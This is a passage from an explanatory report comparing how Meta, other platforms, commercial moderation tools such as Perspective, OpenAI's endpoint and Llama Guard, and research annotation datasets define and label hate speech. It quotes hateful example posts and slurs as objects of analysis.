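| Criminality | Tier 1 for sexual predators, violent criminals and others such as thieves | Tier 1 for predators and violent criminals; "basic criminality" is a Tier 2 insult |
| Saying that a group does not or should not exist | Tier 1 | Gone |
| Slurs, listed stereotypes, mocking hate crimes, hoping for death or disease | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
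| Insults to intelligence or mental health | Tier 2 | Tier 2, except allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation |
| Claims that one group is better than another | Tier 2 | Gone, except unsupported claims about inherent intelligence |
| Contempt and disgust | Tier 2, including "I hate", "I don't like" and "disgusting" | Gone, except saying that the target makes people sick |
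| Swearing at a group | Tier 2, including words for genitals and "bitch" | Tier 2 for variants of "fuck" and for certain sexual or scatological phrases |
| Calls for exclusion | Tier 2, except from health and support groups by gender | Tier 2, with the wider exceptions for sex, gender and sexual orientation |
| Blaming a group for the coronavirus | Prohibited | Gone |

Meta kept its list of ten characteristics but deleted its statement that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote violence offline. The older text required people to make their intention clear whenever they relied on the exceptions for quoted speech, break-ups or single-gender groups. The new text requires this only for slurs and quoted speech. Meta also expanded its ban on political exclusion to include arguing that a group should go to prison.

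The revision weakened protection for migrants more than for the groups on the list, although Meta hardly changed the sentence that protects migrants. In December 2024, Tier 1 still included comparisons to filth and claims that everyone in a group is a thief. Meta moved both to Tier 2, where they remain violations if they target Muslims or Hispanic people but not if they target immigrants.

### The examples Meta gave its moderators

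The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules*, published in January 2025, describes internal training materials that explained the new text with invented posts marked "Allow" or "Remove". Many of the pairs follow from the tiers. Moderators were to remove "All Syrian refugees are rodents", an animal comparison, but allow "Immigrants are grubby, filthy pieces of shit". They were to remove "Muslims make me want to throw up" but allow "Migrants are no better than vomit". They were also to remove "Lesbians are so stupid" and allow "Trans people are mentally ill".

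Other examples clarify points that the public policy leaves open. The materials mark "Mexican immigrants are trash!" as allowed and "Hispanics are as dirty as the ground we walk on" for removal. "Mexican" is a national origin, which is a protected characteristic, so a careful reader of the public policy could easily have decided that the first statement should be removed too. The materials apparently treat the word "immigrants" as changing the target from a nationality to an immigration status, which has no protection against Tier 2 insults.

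Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. According to the materials, users may now make sweeping statements about a group's behaviour, such as "Japanese are all Yakuza". Yet "Black people are all drug dealers" remains prohibited, and the public text bans insults that allege basic criminality. Similarly, users may write "Black people are more violent than Whites", but they may write that white people are more intelligent than Black people only if they claim to have evidence.

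After publication, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told The Intercept that the materials had mistakenly marked one example as allowed. The post used a derogatory word for transgender people beneath a photo of a 17-year-old girl, and Meta had meant it to show what moderators should remove. The document still listed two similar posts as permissible, one of them beneath a photo of high school students. A moderator who learned the policy from the uncorrected examples would have learned to allow a post that Meta wanted removed, and a model trained on that moderator's decisions would have learned the same mistake.

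### Meta's reasons and its critics

Joel Kaplan, then Meta's new head of global policy, said the company revised its rules because its systems for managing content had become too complicated to enforce and because the rules had kept users from discussing immigration and gender as freely as politicians do. He wrote that users should be free to say on Meta's platforms what people can say on television or in Congress.

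Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, told The Intercept that it was "a farce and a lie" to present the new rules as more neutral than the old ones. Klonick called them a concession to one political party and said the earlier limits existed because hate speech often "turns into real-world conduct". The Intercept also cited Myanmar, where the United Nations found that Facebook had played a determining role in the violence against the Rohingya. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had long criticised Meta for removing too much, but thought the examples showed a political change and not simply a wish to allow more expression.

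Kaplan's argument about political debate supports the exceptions on sports, toilets and military service, because these are subjects of legislation and users have to be able to state a position to argue about it. The argument is weak for "Mexican immigrants are trash!", which doesn't propose anything. The claim of neutrality is also hard to defend when the policy permits allegations of mental illness against some protected groups but not others. Meta has a better case on simplicity, since it dropped whole categories of contempt and disgust that would have caught "I don't like" followed by almost any group, though moderators still have to distinguish between two kinds of remark about vomit.

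### Some refugees or all refugees

Meta and its Oversight Board disagreed over the half-group test in 2026. In November 2025, a Facebook user had posted a short video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women", because white people do that too. The councillor never said this, and the video appears to be AI-generated. The user posted it in an album that also contained a real photograph of the councillor and other women at a protest against the far right. The album and video drew more than 5,000 views.

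Two people, including the councillor, reported the post for bullying and harassment. Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review, either then or when both appealed, and one of them took the case to the board. Specialists at Meta then examined the post and left it up. Meta explained in its *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) that it read the sentence as a claim about "the actions of some refugees", not a generalisation about all or most of them.

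On 17 September 2026, a majority of the board found that the video accused refugees as an entire group of serious crime and predatory sexual behaviour (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, 2026). Tier 1 prohibits such accusations against refugees, so Meta had to remove the video. A minority thought the video was aimed at the politician's supposed views, not at all or most refugees, and wanted a higher threshold for removing political speech.

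The sentence says only "they", not "all" or "some", and each reading has some support. The majority's reading seems better, because the fake has a point only if viewers already connect refugees with rape, and nothing in it limits the accusation to a few offenders. The other reading is possible because "even if" can introduce a mere possibility. Neither Meta nor the board disputed the wording of the policy or the post. Labelling this video simply "hateful" or "not hateful" would leave out the fact that people who had months to consider it disagreed.

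Both users reported the post as bullying, but Oversight Board members found no bullying violation because the councillor is a public figure. A majority also declined to order removal for misinformation, though it would have required a "High Risk AI" label. Meta had rejected any label, partly because it considered the post satirical and little seen, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the board also ordered the removal of a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner and made nine recommendations. Meta has to answer recommendations within 60 days but does not have to follow them.

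### Other platforms' rules

YouTube's *Hate speech policy* covers more groups than Meta's. It protects immigration status in full, along with age, veteran status and "victims of a major violent event and their kin". It also refers to purpose more directly than the other policies do. Users may not post content "if the purpose of that content is" to encourage violence or incite hatred against a protected group. YouTube then lists further violations, such as dehumanisation and claims of inferiority, without repeating the purpose test.

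X's basic rule is much shorter and prohibits attacking other people on the basis of listed characteristics. In its *California Terms of Service Report* for late 2023, X stated that its terms do not define "hate speech" or "racism" and pointed to its policies on hateful conduct and abuse. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025) quotes the longer policy, which prohibits targeting people with abuse "based on their perceived membership in a protected category". Because perceived membership is enough, someone who abuses a Sikh they mistake for a Muslim still breaks the rule. In its April 2025 filing, X described restricting a post's reach as an alternative to removing it, so a post that breaks the rule may stay online.

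TikTok (2024) bans explicit and implicit attacks on protected groups. Content that demeans a group only indirectly can stay on the platform, but TikTok may exclude it from the For You feed of recommended videos. TikTok treats an attack as hate rather than bullying if it focuses on a protected characteristic. The protected attributes listed in TikTok's filing with California's attorney general include tribe and immigration status. TikTok still banned content that "promotes hate or attacks people based on protected attributes", according to a summary that the archive ConductAtlas recorded in March 2026.

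Reddit's site-wide rule, rewritten in 2020, prohibits promoting hate based on "identity or vulnerability" and refers to marginalised or vulnerable groups. Volunteer moderators can add stricter rules for their own communities.

| Platform | Groups | Conduct | Intent | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Ten characteristics; migrants and refugees in Tier 1 only | Dehumanisation, slurs, serious accusations, insults, exclusion | Matters mainly for exceptions | Satire, condemnation, reporting, self-reference; several on sex, gender and sexual orientation |
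| YouTube | Age, caste, ethnicity, race, disability, immigration status, nationality, religion, sex, gender, sexual orientation, veterans, victims of major violent events | Promoting violence or hatred, dehumanisation, claims of inferiority, hateful conspiracy claims, denial of major violent events | Purpose test for encouraging violence and inciting hatred | Education, documentary, science, art, public interest |
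| X | Race, ethnicity, national origin, caste, sexual orientation, gender, gender identity, religion, age, disability, serious disease | Attacks and targeted abuse | No test in the basic rule | None in the basic rule |
| TikTok (2024 text) | Race, ethnicity, tribe, caste, national origin, immigration status, religion, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, serious disease; some protection for age | Attacks, threats, dehumanisation, degradation, hateful ideologies | No test in the definition | Indirectly demeaning content may lose recommendation only |
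| Reddit (2020 rule) | Marginalised or vulnerable groups, including by race, religion, immigration status, gender identity and disability | Inciting violence; promoting hate | No test in the rule | No protection for people who promote hate themselves |

Two policies with similar lists can still treat the same video differently because their exceptions differ. YouTube may allow hateful material in a documentary, but the explanation has to appear in the video's images or audio. A disclaimer in the title or description is not enough. YouTube may also make exceptions for parliamentary proceedings and campaign speeches. X's *Violent Speech Policy* allows satire, figures of speech and exaggerated talk between friends when nobody is instigating real harm.

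Platforms generally have separate rules for insults aimed at individuals. X's *Abuse and Harassment* policy prohibits behaviour that "harasses, shames, or degrades others", and X sometimes needs to hear from the person targeted before it can decide. YouTube's hate speech policy protects groups, while its harassment policy protects identifiable individuals. A dataset that labels both kinds of post "abuse" merges categories that the platforms enforce separately.

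### Posts A, B and C on Facebook and YouTube

Post A ("Refugees are filth.") stays up on Facebook because the rules protect refugees only under Tier 1, and since January 2025 comparisons to filth have been at most a Tier 2 violation. The leaked examples about immigrants also suggest that the post would stay up. Under the December 2024 text, it would have been a Tier 1 violation. YouTube would remove the post because it treats immigration status as a protected attribute and its examples of hate speech include calling a protected person "scum of the earth".

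Post B ("You are an idiot. Nobody wants you here.") breaks neither platform's hate speech policy, since it doesn't attack anyone for a protected characteristic. Facebook could remove it only under its bullying rules, which protect private individuals more than public figures. YouTube's harassment rule covers prolonged insults or slurs based on someone's physical traits or protected status, so YouTube probably wouldn't remove the post for a single "idiot".

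Post C, the calm proposal to bar members of a religion from public office, breaks Meta's rule against political exclusion, which covers arguing for "denial of political rights" and makes no exception for a polite tone. Meta says it allows some calls for exclusion in political and religious debate, but its examples concern transgender rights, immigration and homosexuality, and none of its specific exceptions covers excluding believers from office.

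How YouTube would treat Post C is less certain. Its policy has no separate ban on political exclusion, but it forbids calls for "subjugation or domination" and lists as an example the claim that members of a protected group should not be educated at all. If Post C argued that believers are inferior, YouTube would have clear grounds to remove it. Without such a claim, the post might stay up, especially as part of a campaign speech.

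Meta's rules give nearly the opposite results to German law. Post A is probably a crime in Germany but complies with Meta's rules, while Post C is probably legal in Germany but violates Meta's rules. A classifier that reproduced Meta's policy perfectly would misclassify both posts if someone used it to find illegal content in Germany.

### From expansion to retreat

Platform policies mostly expanded until about 2023. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a study by a think tank of that name, traces how TikTok replaced a one-sentence ban on inciting hatred with a detailed policy within a month. The one-sentence version had already added four protected characteristics to those in the terms of service. The detailed version covered attacks, slurs and hateful ideologies. It defined hate speech as content that "does or intends to" attack, threaten or dehumanise people, so content could now break the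 rule without inciting anyone.

Platforms also expanded their rules in less visible ways. In 2019, according to The Future of Free Speech, YouTube extended its harassment policy to prolonged or malicious insults based on protected group status. In 2021 it clarified how its educational exception applied to external links. Twitter's 2017 policy already covered wishes for death or disease, behaviour that incites fear of a group, and repeated slurs. Twitter introduced that policy by arguing that free expression "means little if voices are silenced because people are afraid to speak up" (quoted in The Future of Free Speech).

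People worried about over-removal can reasonably object that each group or type of attack added to a policy makes more lawful speech removable. But a policy's wording is weak evidence of how many posts a platform removes, because the platform can add rules and raise its threshold for removal at the same time. Some additions also clarify existing rules or create exceptions instead of banning more speech.

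Since 2023 several companies have cut protections, most often for transgender people. Meta's revision is one example. Tubefilter's *YouTube’s removal of “gender identity” from hate speech rules* (2025) reported that YouTube had deleted "gender identity and expression" from its list of protected characteristics, along with an example about describing a protected group's status as a mental illness. YouTube still lists sex, gender and sexual orientation, and a moderator could read "gender" as including gender identity, so the deletion alone does not show that enforcement changed. Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded in July 2025 that LinkedIn had removed hate speech protections for transgender people.

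YouTube still fully protects immigration status, while Meta has narrowed its protection. TikTok announced another set of Community Guidelines for 24 September 2026, according to toolongdidntread's *Community Guidelines* (2026). Because these rules change, a set of moderation decisions needs a date as well as a platform name. Labels based on Meta's December 2024 rules would teach a classifier to remove Post A, which Meta's moderators now leave up.

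## Toxicity and hate categories in ready-made moderation tools

Meta can rewrite its rules and retrain its own classifiers to match, but a local newspaper or small forum usually buys or downloads a classifier and adopts the vendor's definition of toxicity or hate. The site can choose the score at which a comment is flagged, but it cannot change which comments the vendor's annotators labeled toxic or hateful.

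### What Perspective measures

Besides the general toxicity score, Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit text. Jigsaw defines an identity attack as a negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity, and this is Perspective's closest category to hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool and found that some researchers set out to study hate speech or political incivility but measured it with the general toxicity score, without mentioning the mismatch.

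Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave. Not everyone reacts that way, since a quarrel can drive away the person under attack but keep onlookers reading. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there.

Jigsaw never fully documented who labelled Perspective's training data or how, but it did publish one large labelled dataset, Civil Comments, which consists of reader comments from news sites. Annotators rated each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "hard to say". Most comments had three to ten annotators, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. Each comment's label is the share of its annotators who chose "very toxic" or "toxic". Perspective's own training data also labels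 comments by the share of annotators who found them toxic.

This step discards severity, because a vote for "very toxic" counts the same as a vote for "toxic". A comment that all ten annotators find mildly rude is labelled 1.0, while a veiled threat that only four of them recognise is labelled 0.4. The label also depends on who votes. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic.

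Conversation AI, the research initiative that created the models, said an early version scored a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised its scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so the final score also reflects that artificial mix.

If a score of 0.7 were an exact probability on that half-toxic dataset, the odds that a comment with that score is toxic would be 7 to 3. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the same score would give odds of (7/3) × (5/95), or about 0.12 to 1, a probability of about 11%. A moderator who removed every comment with that score would be wrong about eight times out of nine. Thresholds on social platforms are generally between 0.5 and 0.7, according to *Toxic Bias* (2023).

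Hartmann and colleagues also describe two problems that few customers could have noticed. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult at the end of a long post doesn't affect the score. This limit is missing from the documentation. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%.

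This process does not establish whether a comment is illegal. The annotators did not have to decide whether it attacked a protected group, what its author intended or what it was likely to cause.

### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw will keep Perspective in service until 31 December 2026 and says it is closing it because demand for a standalone product of this kind has fallen. The company stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas after February and offers no help with moving to another tool. The advice in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, is to use language models instead.

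Jigsaw's definition of toxicity will remain in use after Perspective closes. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on three datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Its documentation warns that it rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Hartmann and colleagues have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare new tools with Perspective.

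### The categories of OpenAI, Llama Guard and MLCommons

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free service that sorts content into 13 fixed categories. Its hate category covers content that expresses, incites or promotes hate based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. Hateful content about any other group (OpenAI's example is chess players) counts as harassment, which covers harassing language towards any target. Both categories have a "threatening" version for content that also involves violence or serious harm.

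Llama Guard is a downloadable language model that Meta built to check what people ask chatbots and what chatbots answer. In the first version, from 2023, the category "violence and hate" included statements that advocate discrimination, contain slurs or voice hateful sentiments against people because of sensitive personal characteristics. Meta gave eight examples of such characteristics. It based later versions on the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that runs tests of AI systems. MLCommons defines hate as responses that demean or dehumanise people on the basis of sensitive personal characteristics. "Responses" means a chatbot's answers, so a site that applies this category to its users' posts is using it for something other than its original purpose. (Customers can also give Llama Guard a policy of their own.)

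| Tool and category | Groups | Insult to one person, no group |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity | None needed | Covered |
| Perspective, identity attack | "Identity", without a list | Not covered |
| OpenAI, hate | Race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status, caste | Not covered |
| OpenAI, harassment | Any target | Covered |
| Llama Guard (2023), violence and hate | Examples: race, colour, religion, national origin, sexual orientation, gender, gender identity, disability | Not covered |
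| MLCommons and later Llama Guard, hate | Sensitive personal characteristics | Not covered |

Neither OpenAI's list nor the examples in the first Llama Guard include age or immigration status. Meta's examples also omit caste and serious disease, which its platform rules protect, so Meta's tool does not reproduce Meta's policy. For many sites, the difference in how the tools treat ordinary insults will matter more. A forum that replaces Perspective with Llama Guard's standard categories will stop flagging most personal abuse, even if both tools work perfectly.

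### The same texts in five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. They used four research datasets with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The services have different categories, so for each dataset they picked the categories that best matched its label and used the highest score among them. The table gives their results for Civil Comments and SBIC, a dataset that focuses on stereotypes and implied hostility.

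| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: toxic texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
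| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

On Civil Comments, Google's service missed far fewer toxic comments than Perspective but wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-generated dataset with few slurs, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. The figures reported for OpenAI's tool on ToxiGen are inconsistent. On a balanced dataset, its accuracy of 70.3% and false alarm rate of 5.6% imply that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts, not the 33.2% given in the paper.

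Customers get little help in choosing a threshold. The audit found such guidance only at Jigsaw, which also warns that a comment scored 0.9 is not necessarily more toxic than one scored 0.7.

### The same sentences about 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, wrote test sentences so that they could change the target and nothing else. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and one of about 55 hostile phrases, and most also urged hostility or violence. The full set had 958,500 hateful sentences and almost 380,000 positive and neutral ones. They tested Perspective, the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general language models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

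The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 in Perspective to 0.943 in Mistral's endpoint. Hostile sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.943 in Mistral's endpoint and 0.417 in OpenAI's. The gap was even wider for praise of hateful groups. Positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members scored above 0.99 in Mistral's endpoint and 0.03 in OpenAI's.

Each system scores text on its own scale, so two systems can give a text different scores and still make the same decision about it. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that Mistral's endpoint flags a text that scores above 0.629, and OpenAI's flags one above about 0.40.

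### Definition, threshold or error

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. In the audit, Perspective reached an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments, which carries Jigsaw's own labels, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the three datasets that other teams had labelled. The AUC is the probability that a tool scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Part of the drop reflects different definitions of what to flag, although the other datasets also contain more hostility without obvious abuse. Amazon's tool matched Perspective on Civil Comments, but Amazon does not disclose its training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tool learned from the same labels.

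Fasching and Lelkes's study design also introduces differences of definition. Their prompt told the language models to rate each text "for hate speech" without defining it, and they treated Perspective's toxicity score as a hate score. Across all systems, hostile sentences averaged 0.822 when they targeted a sexual orientation and 0.500 when they targeted an interest group, such as animal rights activists. A tool with a list of protected characteristics should produce this gap. Some of the "hateful" sentences are also mild. "Some veterans are too sensitive", which follows one of their templates, is hardly hate speech under most definitions.

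Thresholds also account for some of the missed hate speech. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts, but its AUC there was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts.

To see how many of the remaining mistakes were open to dispute, two of the auditors reread 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses from ToxiGen and HateXplain, a dataset of short and mostly explicit posts. Depending on the service, they disagreed with the dataset's label or were unsure in 11% to 24% of the false alarms and 19% to 30% of the misses. "Unsure" also covered texts with a clear label where they could not work out why the tool had failed, so the share that depends on how hate speech is defined is probably smaller. Most of the mistakes also counted as mistakes under the auditors' broad definition of hate speech.

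Some of the tools' flags would be mistakes under any definition. Microsoft's tool flagged the sentence "latinos are NOT less intelligent than white americans", and Amazon's flagged a statement that there is no evidence for a common belief about gay people and mental illness. The auditors also swapped group names in otherwise identical sentences. In harmless sentences, the word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 compared with its heterosexual counterpart. No definition that protects both groups equally can justify that difference. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found, in the published version of *Toxic Bias*, that Perspective would lead to moderation of four times as many tweets in German as in English translation, a difference that a definition can't justify either.

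A written definition would settle some disagreements between vendors, such as whether chess players count as a protected group, but it would not stop a model from reacting to the word "gay". Fasching and Lelkes ran a pilot with ten prompts, some of which included definitions. Each language model rated the sentences almost identically regardless of the prompt, and the models still disagreed with one another.

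### Toxicity as an event

In a paper first posted in 2025 and since revised, Berezin and colleagues argue that better labels would still measure the wrong thing, because toxicity is a property of a communicative event rather than of a text. They define an event as toxic when an audience interprets an utterance in a particular context, sees it as breaking a relevant norm and experiences stress as a result. An obscene insult in Chinese is therefore not toxic if the recipient reads no Chinese, while a flirtatious joke can be toxic even if the speaker meant it as a compliment.

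They would measure two quantities for each reader or group of readers, both between 0 and 1. The first, ν, is how strongly the audience sees the utterance as violating its norms, and the second, σ, is the stress that the utterance causes. A function g combines them:

τ = g(ν, σ), where g(0, σ) = 0 and g(ν, 0) = 0

Toxicity τ is therefore zero if either part is missing. The function could be the product of the two values or the smaller of them. A reader who saw a serious violation (0.8) but felt little stress (0.1) would contribute 0.08 with the product and 0.1 with the minimum. The toxicity of the event is a weighted average over all readers, which can count the people under attack more heavily.

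Existing classifiers could help to estimate ν if their users state which audience and context they assume. To measure stress, Berezin and colleagues suggest using heart rate, skin response or smartwatch data in experiments, and signs of escalation or withdrawal in replies at larger scale. They would also test moderation systems on pairs of cases. The output should be able to change when the wording is the same but the relationship between the speakers is different, but not when an equally harmful insult is put in code.

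This explains why a tool that sees only text struggles with reclaimed slurs and with people who quote abuse to condemn it. But the paper reports no experiment showing that the alternative works. A platform often has to act before anyone has replied, when there is no stress to measure, and readers' reactions are sensitive personal data. Stress is also a poor guide to incitement. In a closed group whose members already despise refugees, Post A might upset nobody, although such an audience may be the easiest to incite. The framework lets a platform count refugees as part of the audience even if they never see the post, but the platform would then have to guess their reaction from the text and whatever context it has.

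### Posts A, B and C in the tools' categories

Post A ("Refugees are filth.") is rude and disrespectful, so it fits Perspective's definition of toxicity. It is also an identity attack if being a refugee counts as an identity. Under OpenAI's wording it belongs in harassment, because the hate category does not list refugee status. A site that removed only what OpenAI's endpoint labels "hate" could therefore leave up a post that is probably a crime in Germany. The model might still label the post as hate if OpenAI's annotators treated refugees like a nationality. MLCommons' definition covers dehumanising language, so whether it includes this post depends on whether refugee status is a sensitive personal characteristic.

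Post B ("You are an idiot. Nobody wants you here.") is toxic by Perspective's definition and harassment by OpenAI's. It doesn't fit either the first or the later version of Llama Guard's hate category because it mentions no group.

Post C, the calm proposal to bar members of a religion from public office, contains no insult, so under Perspective's definition it is toxic only if readers find it unreasonable enough to leave the discussion. The name of the religion might raise its score, but that would be the same error as when the word "gay" raises a score. OpenAI's hate category covers religion, but people could reasonably disagree about whether a polite call for exclusion promotes hate. The first Llama Guard's category includes advocating discrimination, so it plainly covers the post. The short definition in later versions covers the post only if the proposal demeans believers, so a site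 that updated Llama Guard may have changed its rule on Post C without noticing.

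## How a definition becomes instructions for annotators

Most definitions of hate speech are a sentence or two long, and annotators who work through thousands of posts soon meet cases that the definition doesn't settle. The people who build a dataset settle these cases when they choose the posts, write the instructions, recruit the annotators and combine their answers. Three collections of English-language tweets show how much depends on these choices. *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016) labels tweets as racist, sexist or neither. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) tries to separate hate speech from language that is merely offensive. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) sorts about 80,000 tweets into four categories.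 Researchers have since trained and tested many classifiers on all three collections.

### Choosing which posts to label

A definition of hate speech doesn't specify where to look for it. Founta and colleagues estimate that abusive tweets make up 0.1% to 3% of all tweets, depending on the type of abuse, so annotators given a purely random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless posts. Researchers therefore search for likely examples, and their search terms limit which kinds of hate speech are included before anyone applies the definition.

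Waseem and Hovy used 17 search terms, including "islam terrorism", "feminazi" and "MKR", short for the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted many sexist tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) point out in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that most of the tweets labelled sexist concern debates over the show, and most of those labelled racist are anti-Muslim. Nine users wrote all 1,972 racist tweets, so the dataset's examples of racism are mostly what those nine people wrote about Muslims and Islam, however broad the written criteria are.

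Davidson and colleagues started from Hatebase, a list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech, and drew about 25,000 tweets that contained at least one of them. The list found much more offensive language than hate speech. *Beyond Toxic* (Korotkova and Chung, 2023) reports that 5.8% of the tweets in the dataset are labeled hate speech, 77.4% offensive language and 16.8% neither. (The original paper gives 5% and 76% for the first two.) Some of the harmless tweets were included only because the list contained words such as "bird" and "charlie". The annotators never saw hateful posts that lacked a listed term.

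Founta and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by taking seven eighths of their tweets at random. They chose the rest for a strongly negative tone and at least one offensive word. When they compared 10,000 tweets of each kind, abuse and hate made up almost half of the labels, but apparently only about four percentage points of that share came from the random tweets.

### Turning a phrase into questions

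An annotator can't apply a phrase such as "insult to human dignity" until someone decides what to look for. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, collected 98 definitions, interviewed seven researchers and asked ten to sort the resulting themes. They then turned part of the result into 39 statements about a post. "Insult to human dignity" became five of them, including "This post describes other people as inferior" and "The post judges people based on stereotypes". Other statements, such as "This writer probably fears women", require a guess about the author, so two careful annotators can disagree without either making a mistake.

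The checklist from Waseem and Hovy has the same weakness. They counted a tweet as offensive if it met any one of 11 criteria. Annotators can easily check whether a tweet contains a racial slur, but it is much harder for them to say whether it criticises a minority "without a well founded argument" or supports a "problematic" hashtag, because they have to rely on their own idea of a good argument or a bad hashtag.

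Davidson and colleagues gave their annotators one definition of hate speech and a paragraph explaining it. The definition covers language that expresses hatred of a targeted group or aims to demean, humiliate or insult its members. It doesn't list any groups, whereas 18 of the 20 datasets that Khurana and colleagues compared specify target groups. But 14 of the 20 don't specify what kind of reference to the group a post must contain, such as a slur or a stereotype.

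Founta and colleagues changed their labels because annotators confused some of them. They began with seven labels, each with its own definition, and tried them on 300 tweets. They then had 10 to 20 annotators label each of 88 of the inappropriate tweets. People used "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" almost interchangeably, so the researchers merged the three into "abusive". They dropped "cyberbullying" because hardly anyone chose it and a single tweet can't show repeated behaviour. The final labels were abusive, hateful, normal and spam.

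### Examples and exceptions

A definition can use a clear phrase such as "incites violence" and still not settle how severe a post must be. "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both incite violence, and Khurana and colleagues use the pair to argue that guidelines should discuss examples of severity. Exceptions matter as much as examples. Under the first of Waseem and Hovy's 11 criteria, a sexist or racial slur is enough on its own for a post to qualify. Davidson and colleagues told annotators nearly the opposite, that a word, however offensive, doesn't necessarily make a tweet hate speech. They wanted to exclude tweets in which people quote rap lyrics, for example, or use a reclaimed slur among themselves.

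Suppose a fan tweets a favourite rap line that uses a sexist slur for women. On a literal reading of Waseem and Hovy, the slur makes the tweet sexist, which counts as hate speech in their dataset. Under the instructions from Davidson and colleagues, the tweet is offensive but not hate speech. Founta and colleagues make no exception for quotations and define abusive language as rude or hurtful language that uses profanity, so "abusive" fits best, although an annotator who thinks the line demeans women could choose "hateful".

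Post C, the calm proposal to bar members of a religion from public office, divides the datasets differently. If the religion is a minority faith, the post probably meets at least one of the 11 criteria, such as seeking to silence a minority. Under the other two sets of instructions, annotators look for hatred, insult or rudeness, so they could easily label the post "neither" or "normal".

### Recruiting annotators and merging their answers

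Someone has to interpret the words that remain vague, and a definition rarely specifies who. Waseem and Hovy labelled the tweets themselves and asked a 25-year-old student of gender studies to review the labels. They and the reviewer agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84. When the reviewer changed a label, 98% of the changes were to "neither", often because the tweet gave too little context. For example, the researchers had labelled a complaint about "horrible #lemontarts" on the cooking show as sexist, and the reviewer disagreed.

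The other two teams hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Founta and colleagues required them to confirm that they had read the definitions, and at first paid them five cents to label ten tweets. The workers came from 114 countries, and 48% were from Venezuela, although all the tweets were in English. Annotators in Venezuela may not recognise an insult that depends on American or British politics.

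| | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson and colleagues | Founta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 16,914 | 24,802 | About 80,000 |
| Selection | 17 search terms | Terms from Hatebase | 87.5% random, 12.5% likely abuse |
| Instructions | 11 criteria, any one sufficient | One definition and a paragraph of explanation | A definition for each label |
| Annotators | The researchers and one reviewer | At least three crowdworkers per tweet | Five crowdworkers per tweet |
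| Result | Racism 12%, sexism 20%, neither 68% | Hate speech 5.8%, offensive 77.4%, neither 16.8% | Abusive 11%, hateful 7.5%, normal 59%, spam 22.5% (shares of all votes) |

The last decision is how many votes a label needs. Davidson and colleagues used the majority, which made about 5% of the tweets hate speech, but requiring a unanimous vote would have reduced that to 1.3%. So at least one annotator disagreed with about three quarters of their hate speech labels, compared with only about 30% of their offensive language labels. In the dataset from Founta and colleagues, about 7.5% of the tweets received their label from just two of the five annotators. Khurana and colleagues also report that some retweets in that dataset have different labels despite having identical text.

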